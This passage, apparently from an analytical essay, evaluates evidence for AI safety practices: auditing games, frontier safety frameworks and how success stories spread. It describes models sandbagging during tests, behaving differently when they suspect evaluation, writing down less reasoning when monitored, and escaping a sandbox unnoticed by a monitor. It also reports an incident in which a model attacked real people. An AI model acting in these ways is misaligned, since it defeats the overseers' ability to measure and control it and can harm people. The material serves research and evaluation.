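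This fits the view that auditors need deep access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The game also included no problem-free models, so it could not show whether the successful teams would have raised false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added that check. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few precautions. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones with distracting habits. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly, wrongly accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified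 two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from a test restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still train every model this way before measuring its dangerous abilities, without working out which ones were sandbagging.

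Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a much larger scale in *AuditBench* and produced the strongest comparison of this kind. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times using ordinary conversation alone and 16 more times with each of 12 tools added, for a total of 896 investigations per condition.

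The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. Since the models and the agent stayed the same, the tool is by far the most likely reason for the difference. Another tool, designed to make models more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. People who tell success stories about audits would have little reason to mention a plausible tool that made the audits worse.

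The 58.0% is an average over models of very different difficulty. Success across all tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The scoring was also generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

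### Is a planted fault a fair target?

Critics object that a planted fault is an artificial target. The researchers share the concern but disagree about which way it distorts the results. Sheshadri and colleagues think their faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because short, narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find than accidental ones, because they trained their models to underperform without having to write out a plan that an auditor could read.

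Researchers know what a red team should find only when they have planted the fault themselves. When a red team finds nothing in a commercial model, nobody can tell whether the model was sound or the team missed something. If researchers planted the faults, they can count how many the team missed.

Knowing how often auditors miss faults makes a clean audit easier to interpret. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault and that auditors never raise false alarms. If they would find a fault 35.5% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 6.7%. If they would find it 58% of the time, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

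These calculations hold for a real model only if its faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. The reply is therefore convincing for comparing auditing tools, but less so for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted fault, since no one knows which kinds will most resemble the faults of future models.

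### Changing what a model learns

Filters offer little protection once people can download a model, because they can run the model without the filters. Removing dangerous material from the training data is an attempt to build the protection into the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with models trained on unfiltered data. They then trained both further on the dangerous subject, as someone trying to restore the missing knowledge might. The models trained on filtered data resisted this better.

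This is a strong design because the researchers controlled the training from the beginning. With a commercial model, outsiders can only guess what it would have learned from different data. But a developer has to decide what to remove before training starts, and the same material may be useful to legitimate scientists. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that the method works better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

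In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from users, and compared the same models before and after the training. Covert actions became much rarer in their tests but did not disappear. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from that awareness.

### When a model knows it is being tested

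A short calculation shows how serious this problem could be. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is being tested. The misbehaviour that researchers measure is then

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it believes it is being tested) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves 2% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 10% of tests, researchers measure a misbehaviour rate of 18.2%. If training then teaches it to recognise 90% of tests and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. The training appears to have removed about four fifths of the misbehaviour, but the model would behave exactly as before in real use.

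Recent models often consider that they might be in an evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of AISI reported in December that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

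A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour with Mythos 5.2. Its investigators looked for signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how those choices changed, or by how much. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or taken more risks because it thought nothing was real.

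A news report says OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The researchers tested this by changing what the agents believed about being monitored.

The opposite effect appeared after AISI's July 2026 incident, in which agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the test was a simulation.

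XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The same incident also led them to disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Comparing old and new models cannot settle this if both explanations predict the same result.

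Researchers could make progress by varying models' awareness of being tested separately from their training. They could run each model on the same task with strong, weak and no hints that it was a test, then compare models at similar levels of awareness. AISI has started on a related problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes turning tasks from real use into tests, to learn whether models recognise a test from the task itself or from its artificial surroundings. The researchers measured how often models mentioned being tested without prompting, and how well they could tell tests from real use when asked. The first measure may be too low, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

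A model's awareness of its situation matters much less for the classifier experiments, which measured how much forbidden information attackers could extract, because a filter can block an answer regardless of that awareness. It affects audits and training against covert behaviour more, since both depend on how the model itself behaves.

### From blocked answers to less harm

All these experiments measure proxy outcomes. Sharma and colleagues tried to connect theirs to actual harm with a simple model of a multi-step scientific process. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, based on the most successful participant's results. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

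They present this as an illustration, and its assumptions could easily fail. An attacker who has found one working method may be able to reuse it, so success on one step makes success on the next more likely. Someone with some training could fill gaps from textbooks, while a complete novice might fail even with every answer. The attacker could also switch to a less protected model. The experiment shows convincingly that classifiers make one model much less helpful to attackers, but it doesn't show how many attacks that prevents.

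Developers also ran many of these tests on their own methods. Anthropic employed everyone who worked on the 2026 classifier study, and it sells the models the classifiers protect. The company published unflattering results, including the 44% refusal rate and the experts' successful jailbreaks, and outside groups such as AISI attacked several versions. But Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security reasons, which makes their work hard for outsiders to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom also work at Anthropic, released their models and testing system so that others can rerun the experiment.

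A sound result can go out of date when attackers or models improve. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. Refusals and monitoring are separate safeguards, and the result suggests that monitoring has become less effective, even though the model often refused.

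For common harms, a company could run an experiment that measures the harm itself. It could introduce a new safeguard against fraud in a few regions at a time, in random order, and compare reported losses between regions with the safeguard and regions still waiting for it. Those losses would include fraud committed with other companies' models, so the comparison would account for attackers who switched to those models. The experiment would work only if the company's users committed enough fraud to affect the totals, and if most of their victims lived in the same region as they did.

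## Observation of company conduct: delays, commitments and safety frameworks

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI companies to delay a model or adopt a safety policy. When a success story is about a company's restraint or promise, the evidence comes from observing what companies do and asking whether they would have done it anyway.

### Claude in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Amodei explained Anthropic's decision on an investor's podcast in February 2026. NDTV quotes him as saying the company worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the choice "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

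The race began despite Anthropic's restraint. Google announced a rival to ChatGPT in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March. The claim that the restraint prevented an arms race therefore fails a hoop test. The restraint could still have delayed the race, but at most by the time between when Claude could have launched and when ChatGPT did. That was less than a year, since Amodei dates the early version of Claude to 2022.

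Google's haste supports part of Amodei's reasoning, since it suggests that a striking release puts pressure on rivals. But Anthropic was far less well known than OpenAI, so an early Claude might have attracted less attention. Amodei also said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were. Like the staged release of GPT-2, the delay therefore depended on rivals also waiting.

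The best argument that the delay mattered is that even a few months are valuable if safety researchers use them, and that Anthropic gave up revenue to get them. Giving up revenue makes the stated motive more believable, but it does not show how much the delay helped. The account also comes from the head of a company that presents itself as careful, and it dates from more than three years after the event. To judge the effect, researchers would need to know why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did, and what safety work Anthropic finished in the extra months.

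### If-then commitments

Companies write frontier safety frameworks so that restraint depends less on decisions made at the last minute. A framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities will trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. It worked like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, and the safeguards that a model with that capability would need.
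2. It tests new models for the capability.
3. If a model has the capability, or the company cannot show that it falls well short, the company must put the stricter safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company waits.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models were at ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not protect a model adequately.

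The third step puts the burden of proof on the company. If uncertainty counted in favour of release, a developer could avoid its own safeguards by testing badly.

### The ASL-3 activation

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called this the "first real test" of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

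The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short of this threshold but had improved on related tasks. After releasing that model, the company decided to give its next top model, Claude Opus 4, the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. The policy therefore influenced Anthropic before any test of Claude Opus 4 could trigger its requirements.

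The tests, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, gave mixed results.

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People without specialist help plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Scores 2.53 times those of people without the model | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk |
| The model carries out two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72, with five attempts | Below 0.5 rules out concern; above 0.8 confirms it |
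| The model answers 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% |
| Biosecurity specialists question the model | Substantially more risk in some areas, but still critical errors | None fixed |

The first test was a controlled trial with 8 to 10 people in each group. Each participant had up to two days to write a plan, either with basic internet resources alone or with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The average scores were 25% without the model and 63% with it. Every plan contained critical failures.

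The ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but groups this small make it unreliable. If the people without the model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. The trial also could not have reached the upper threshold, because with the comparison group averaging 25%, even perfect scores from everyone using Claude would have been only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative upper threshold was a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. The result could therefore be somewhat reassuring or inconclusive, but it could not have confirmed a serious danger. Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

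The company then put filters around the model, using the constitutional classifiers already described. At first, these targeted only biological weapons. The company also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and let vetted users apply for exemptions.

Other measures protected the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls. One required a second person to approve access to the weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. A hypothetical 1-terabyte file, for example, would take a little over two hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which would give the company more time to notice a theft.

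### What Anthropic would have done without a framework

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gives the most direct testimony in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on dangerous topics without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. Installing them required work from many departments with other priorities, including those that ran the production systems, handled customer complaints and dealt with partner companies. These departments cooperated because the goal was public and an official was responsible for meeting it.

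Karnofsky had a stake in the policy's success, but he describes its failures and is unsure whether jailbreak resistance was worth so much effort. He also explains how the policy affected particular decisions. For example, when staff considered weakening a filter, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in their next public update.

A comparison with other companies is less helpful, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks as well as Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues report that both also strengthened their safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that new models might help people make biological weapons. The similar conduct of all three companies could reflect either the frameworks or a shared fear of a biological attack. Without a framework, Anthropic would probably still have trained Claude to refuse dangerous requests, as it already did,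 and might have added some filters. Karnofsky's evidence suggests that the filters would have been weaker or added later.

Anthropic changed its security standard as well as its practices. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that handled the weights. Anthropic's reason was that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than a theft. This is plausible, but the timing makes the activation weaker evidence that the policy held the company to a standard it had set in advance. Karnofsky writes that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

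Nobody knows whether the protections prevented an attack. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had neither compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high nor a good enough argument that it was low. Anthropic also acknowledged that the protections were weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance, or who took a route to a weapon that the company had not concentrated on.

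### Revised promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered the tests to warn of those capabilities.

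A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy. The company dropped its commitment to hold back models until it had reduced their risks to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.
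- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting weights against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. Outside these situations it would "strongly consider" a pause but has not promised one. The conditions are demanding because companies rarely know how far along their rivals are.

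OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it said in its revised framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The idea dates back to the first frameworks. In 2023 METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, suggested that a company might continue its work if others created unacceptable risks, provided it openly admitted that this work was no longer safe.

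Karnofsky thinks the rigid promises were doing harm. If staff had found that a model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop on its own, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure. He also expects that such a policy would not make any leading company pause for long on its own. He thinks the best goals are ambitious but achievable, as jailbreak resistance turned out to be.

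Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. People who relied on that promise had reason to feel let down, since its value lay in holding the company back when doing so was against its interests. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that it gave people a different impression.

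The record supports the claim that the policy made Anthropic work harder on safeguards it was able to implement. It does not show that a framework can stop a company from building a model, because Anthropic withdrew the policy's strongest promise before having to keep it.

### Scoring sixteen companies

A single company's best-known decision may not be typical of the industry. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies.

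They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time at first. They would have agreed about half the time if they had given points at random at the study's average rate. Many of the scores therefore required judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

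Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The table shows the best area and the two weakest areas the study highlights.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models; the other half averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
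| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 22.9% for the protection of weights, but that figure cannot be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 20.8%.

A company can score zero without having broken its promise, because most of the commitments did not require publication and a company might keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each security indicator at least one company had published evidence, so others could probably disclose more.

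### Compliance and effectiveness

Even a perfect score would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so we cannot tell from it which practices were new.

A company can also take a promised step without reducing the harm. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, but they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Crediting useful steps even when a company's other conduct works against them is a reasonable way to score promises, but it does not measure children's safety.

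Under a safety framework, the company itself usually decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. If it sets the threshold too high or tests too weakly, it can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it follows its policy, but under that policy the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

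The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, with an advisory panel representing 30 countries. In its November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues concluded that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between uses. They wrote that the evidence has gaps partly because AI is developing so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

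The update does report progress on one proxy, the success rate of prompt injection, which is the kind of attack used in the public competition described earlier. Developers' own figures showed the rate falling slightly, though attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers are combining several safeguards, much as the biologists combined physical and biological containment. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell which safeguard was responsible when nothing goes wrong.

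### Comparisons across companies and over time

Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and non-members averaged 41%. Neither difference shows that signing early or joining the forum improved a company's conduct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

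Comparing how much companies' safety changed would be more informative than comparing how safe they are at one time. In an invented example, companies that adopt a framework improve from 40 to 60 on some measure of safety over two years, while the others improve from 20 to 35. The others gained 15 points without a framework, so if both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the framework accounts for only 5 of the adopters' 20 points.

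There are too few AI developers to compare those with and without safety frameworks precisely. If three of six developers had a framework and frameworks made no difference, those three would still have the three best safety records by chance one time in 20. Even this perfect result would be only moderately strong evidence, and one unusual company could prevent it.

Companies also change many things at once. Anthropic introduced a more capable model, new filters and new security controls on the same day in May 2025, so a count of incidents before and after could not separate their effects. The spread of frameworks is just as hard to explain. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. But Karnofsky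 and METR had been promoting the idea in 2023, and companies made further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those efforts could have led several companies to adopt frameworks without copying Anthropic.

Selective disclosure distorts both kinds of comparison, as it does incident counts. Researchers could avoid this by using measurements that don't require a company's cooperation. They could run the same set of attacks on every major public model each month, then check whether resistance improved after each company adopted a framework. Because companies adopted frameworks at different times, those without one yet would serve as a comparison group. The set would have to include new attacks, since companies could otherwise improve their scores by blocking only the attacks they knew.

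Companies could supply the rest of the evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. Outsiders could check the report against budgets, staffing and release plans from before the commitment.

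## How the stories spread and whether they steer effort

A success story can change what people do even if the practice it describes prevented no harm. For that to happen, people have to remember the story, rely on it in a decision, and decide differently than they would have without it. Experiments provide good evidence about memory, but there is less evidence about decisions. Figures on money and research mostly show where effort went, not why.

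### Why people remember stories

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) tested how long people's beliefs are influenced by stories and by statistics. Each of the 985 participants considered three hypothetical products, such as a restaurant, and guessed how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. They had no reason at first to expect more good reviews than bad ones, so their starting estimate was 50%.

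For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a single randomly selected review that described the customer's experience. In one such review, a man named Justin was served stale fish and the waiter was rude. For the third product, they learned nothing more. They made their guesses immediately and again a day later, and accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $30.

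| Information | Average shift from 50%, immediately | Average shift a day later | Remembered its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 percentage points | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 percentage points | 12.3 | 61% |

The statistics moved beliefs slightly more than the stories at first. According to the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the effect of a statistic faded by 73% in a day and that of a story by 32%. The stories' later advantage came from memory, since there was almost no difference between the two among people who correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen and which way it pointed.

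Graeber and colleagues think people confuse one statistic with another, while the details of a story keep it distinct. Further experiments support this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics widened as the number of products rose from one to three and then six, and stories faded faster when they resembled one another. A statistic's effect lasted longer when the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review to go with it.

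Someone who hears that GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker, and also hears what share of attacks a filter blocked, will probably remember the story for longer. This extrapolates from an experiment that used product reviews and covered a single day. The experiment also makes stories look more reliable than they often are, because the researchers chose each review at random, whereas people choose success stories because they ended well. The random choice made each review fair evidence about the product, and people's first reaction to it was close to what Bayes' rule would justify.

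Correcting a story may not completely undo its effect. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on each of four hypothetical companies, sometimes with a story to support it. They then told participants whether the verdict was about that company or a different one. Participants should have ignored a verdict about a different company, but it still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point when given alone and by 4.2 when given with a story. Stories with more neutral descriptions had no more effect than verdicts alone.

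About a third of the stories' extra effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. The effect is small, but it suggests that readers may keep some of the impression that GPT-4 planned the whole TaskRabbit scheme, even after learning how much help it had.

### From memory to decisions

Brändström, Bynander and ’t Hart (2004) describe two explanations scholars give for why policymakers invoke the past. The cognitive explanation is that policymakers use it to understand their situation and weigh their options, while the political explanation is that they use it opportunistically. If the political explanation is right, a success story may accompany a decision without influencing it.

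In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that analogies do influence decisions. The book uses interviews with senior American officials and declassified documents about the Vietnam War to trace the officials' choices to three analogies: the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler, and France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. In *Parallels, prescience and the past*, Mumford (2015) lists the six functions that Khong thinks analogies serve. They help leaders define a situation, judge what is at stake, find a response, and assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. Mumford thinks that since the attacks of September 2001, leaders have increasingly chosen analogies to suit their ideology.

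Public speeches are poor evidence for deciding between these views, because a leader who reasoned from an analogy and one who only wanted to win support for a decision would both mention the analogy. Private papers from before the decision are much better evidence. For example, the Future of Life Institute's answer about Asilomar defended a pause it had already proposed. Minutes showing that its staff discussed Asilomar before deciding to propose the pause would be stronger evidence that the story influenced the decision.

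Leaders who sincerely reason from history can still reason badly. In *Thinking in Time*, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May describe how this happened in the Korean War. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, President Truman saw North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s, and none of his advisers questioned the comparison. The comparison supported repelling the invaders, but Truman went further than he thought the League of Nations should have gone in the 1930s. He sent troops on into North Korea, and China entered the war. In 1976 the swine flu scare reminded President Ford of the 1918 influenza epidemic, but the new epidemic never came.

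Neustadt and May advise policymakers to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, then list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. For an AI pause modelled on the biologists' moratorium, the known facts are that scientists openly deferred some experiments and resumed them under rules. It is unclear whether Soviet laboratories did the same in secret. It is only a presumption that companies competing for customers would behave like academic biologists.

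The moment chosen for a historical comparison also matters. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared the American position in Vietnam with France's in 1954 and found almost nothing in common. Neustadt and May point out that 1950 or 1951, before France had committed half a million men, would have been a better comparison. People who compare AI with genetics in 1974 are choosing a time when genetics had almost no industry. A few years later, once biotechnology had obvious commercial prospects, a pause might have been much harder to arrange.

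### Borrowing from Asilomar

Many later meetings have imitated the 1975 conference. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a follow-up meeting in 2000 where participants agreed that the original model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become polarised, promises about containment had failed to calm disputes over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves. Organisers of later meetings on synthetic biology, geoengineering and the editing of human embryos kept the format but tried to include more kinds of expert.

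In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where participants agreed on 23 voluntary principles for AI. The institute's 2023 pause letter cited these principles as "widely-endorsed".

The biologists had stopped work before they met to write rules, but the AI researchers wrote principles first, and the call for a pause came six years later. The biologists' moratorium also covered named experiments and came from people who did that kind of work, whereas the 2023 letter asked companies to stop their most valuable projects. Blue and Hogan think the institute also copied the faults of the biologists' meeting by letting technology developers define the problem and leaving the public to react.

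The borrowing is well documented, but it is harder to tell whether it changed anything. The institute had already brought AI experts together in Puerto Rico in 2015, without the Asilomar setting, and the 2017 conference was a sequel to that meeting. Without the precedent, the institute would probably still have held a second meeting and might well have published principles somewhere else. The precedent may have made these principles more prominent, and Blue and Hogan report that the principles helped set the agenda for later statements of AI ethics. Comparing how often later documents copied these principles and other early ones would help measure the precedent's effect.

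### What people take from nuclear history

Hatz found the 43 works in the review of nuclear analogies by searching academic databases and the web for writing that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. This was a sensible way to collect lessons, but it cannot show how often the analogy helps, because someone who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful for AI may have had no recommendations to publish.

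Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons object that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies, while a nuclear weapon is a specific military device. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, and gives three ways it can help.

The first is to supply concepts. Mutual assured destruction, the idea that countries avoid nuclear war because each could destroy the other, inspired a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this proposal, the threat of attacks on important AI infrastructure would deter any country from trying to dominate the world with superintelligent AI.

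Failures can also serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Researchers whom Hatz cites infer that countries will reject an AI agreement that locks in a rival's lead.

Precedents can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Governments seriously considered international control of nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as unthinkable.

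Hatz is right that AI need not closely resemble nuclear weapons for these uses, which draw on the analogy for ideas. But the success stories are usually cited to show that a practice works, and that does require similarity. Physicists' success in withholding a measurement from German scientists in 1940 is evidence for secrecy in AI only if AI research leaks at a similar rate and is equally hard for rivals to repeat.

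### Red-teaming in official policy

Red-teaming entered official policy soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The White House commitments of that July covered red-teaming by companies' own staff and by outsiders, and described it as important for building successful products, winning public confidence and guarding against national security threats. They also called red-teaming an open area of scientific inquiry.

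In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to the government. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for the tests. The order's stated purpose was to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July the European Union published a code of practice that lists red-teaming as one way to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of such models to identify and reduce large-scale risks.

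These reasons all concern what red-teaming is meant to achieve, and none of the three documents relies on a case in which a red team prevented harm. The TaskRabbit story may still have influenced them, since it was only four months old when the companies made their commitments. But red-teaming was already common in military planning and computer security, and several of the companies were doing it. Drafts or correspondence in which officials cited the GPT-4 tests would be evidence that the story had an influence.

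The three policies should not count as three separate endorsements either. The people who wrote the later policies knew about the earlier ones and could have adopted red-teaming because it had become a standard requirement. That would be a precedent effect, but the precedent would be an earlier policy rather than a success story.

### Where the money went

A dataset compiled in 2026 records 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. It itemises $763.6 million in grants. Grants for AI governance, the study and design of rules for AI, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Evaluations, or tests of what models can do, had no itemised grants before 2024 but had received about $96.7 million by the end of 2025.

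About two thirds of the money for evaluations came from Canada, Australia and the European Union. Some of it is in announced budgets that will take four or five years to spend, and the dataset counts the full budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes as spending on evaluations. The increase is real, but it could look much smaller and slower if the money were dated and classified differently.

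Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, received only about $1 million in itemised grants. The number of new papers matching its search terms rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The compiler calculates that this is about 37 times as much research as you would expect from the average ratio of papers to grants. But the grants exclude both the salaries that AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers and a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, which the dataset lists separately. Companies and investors may therefore have paid for the research that the grants don't account for.

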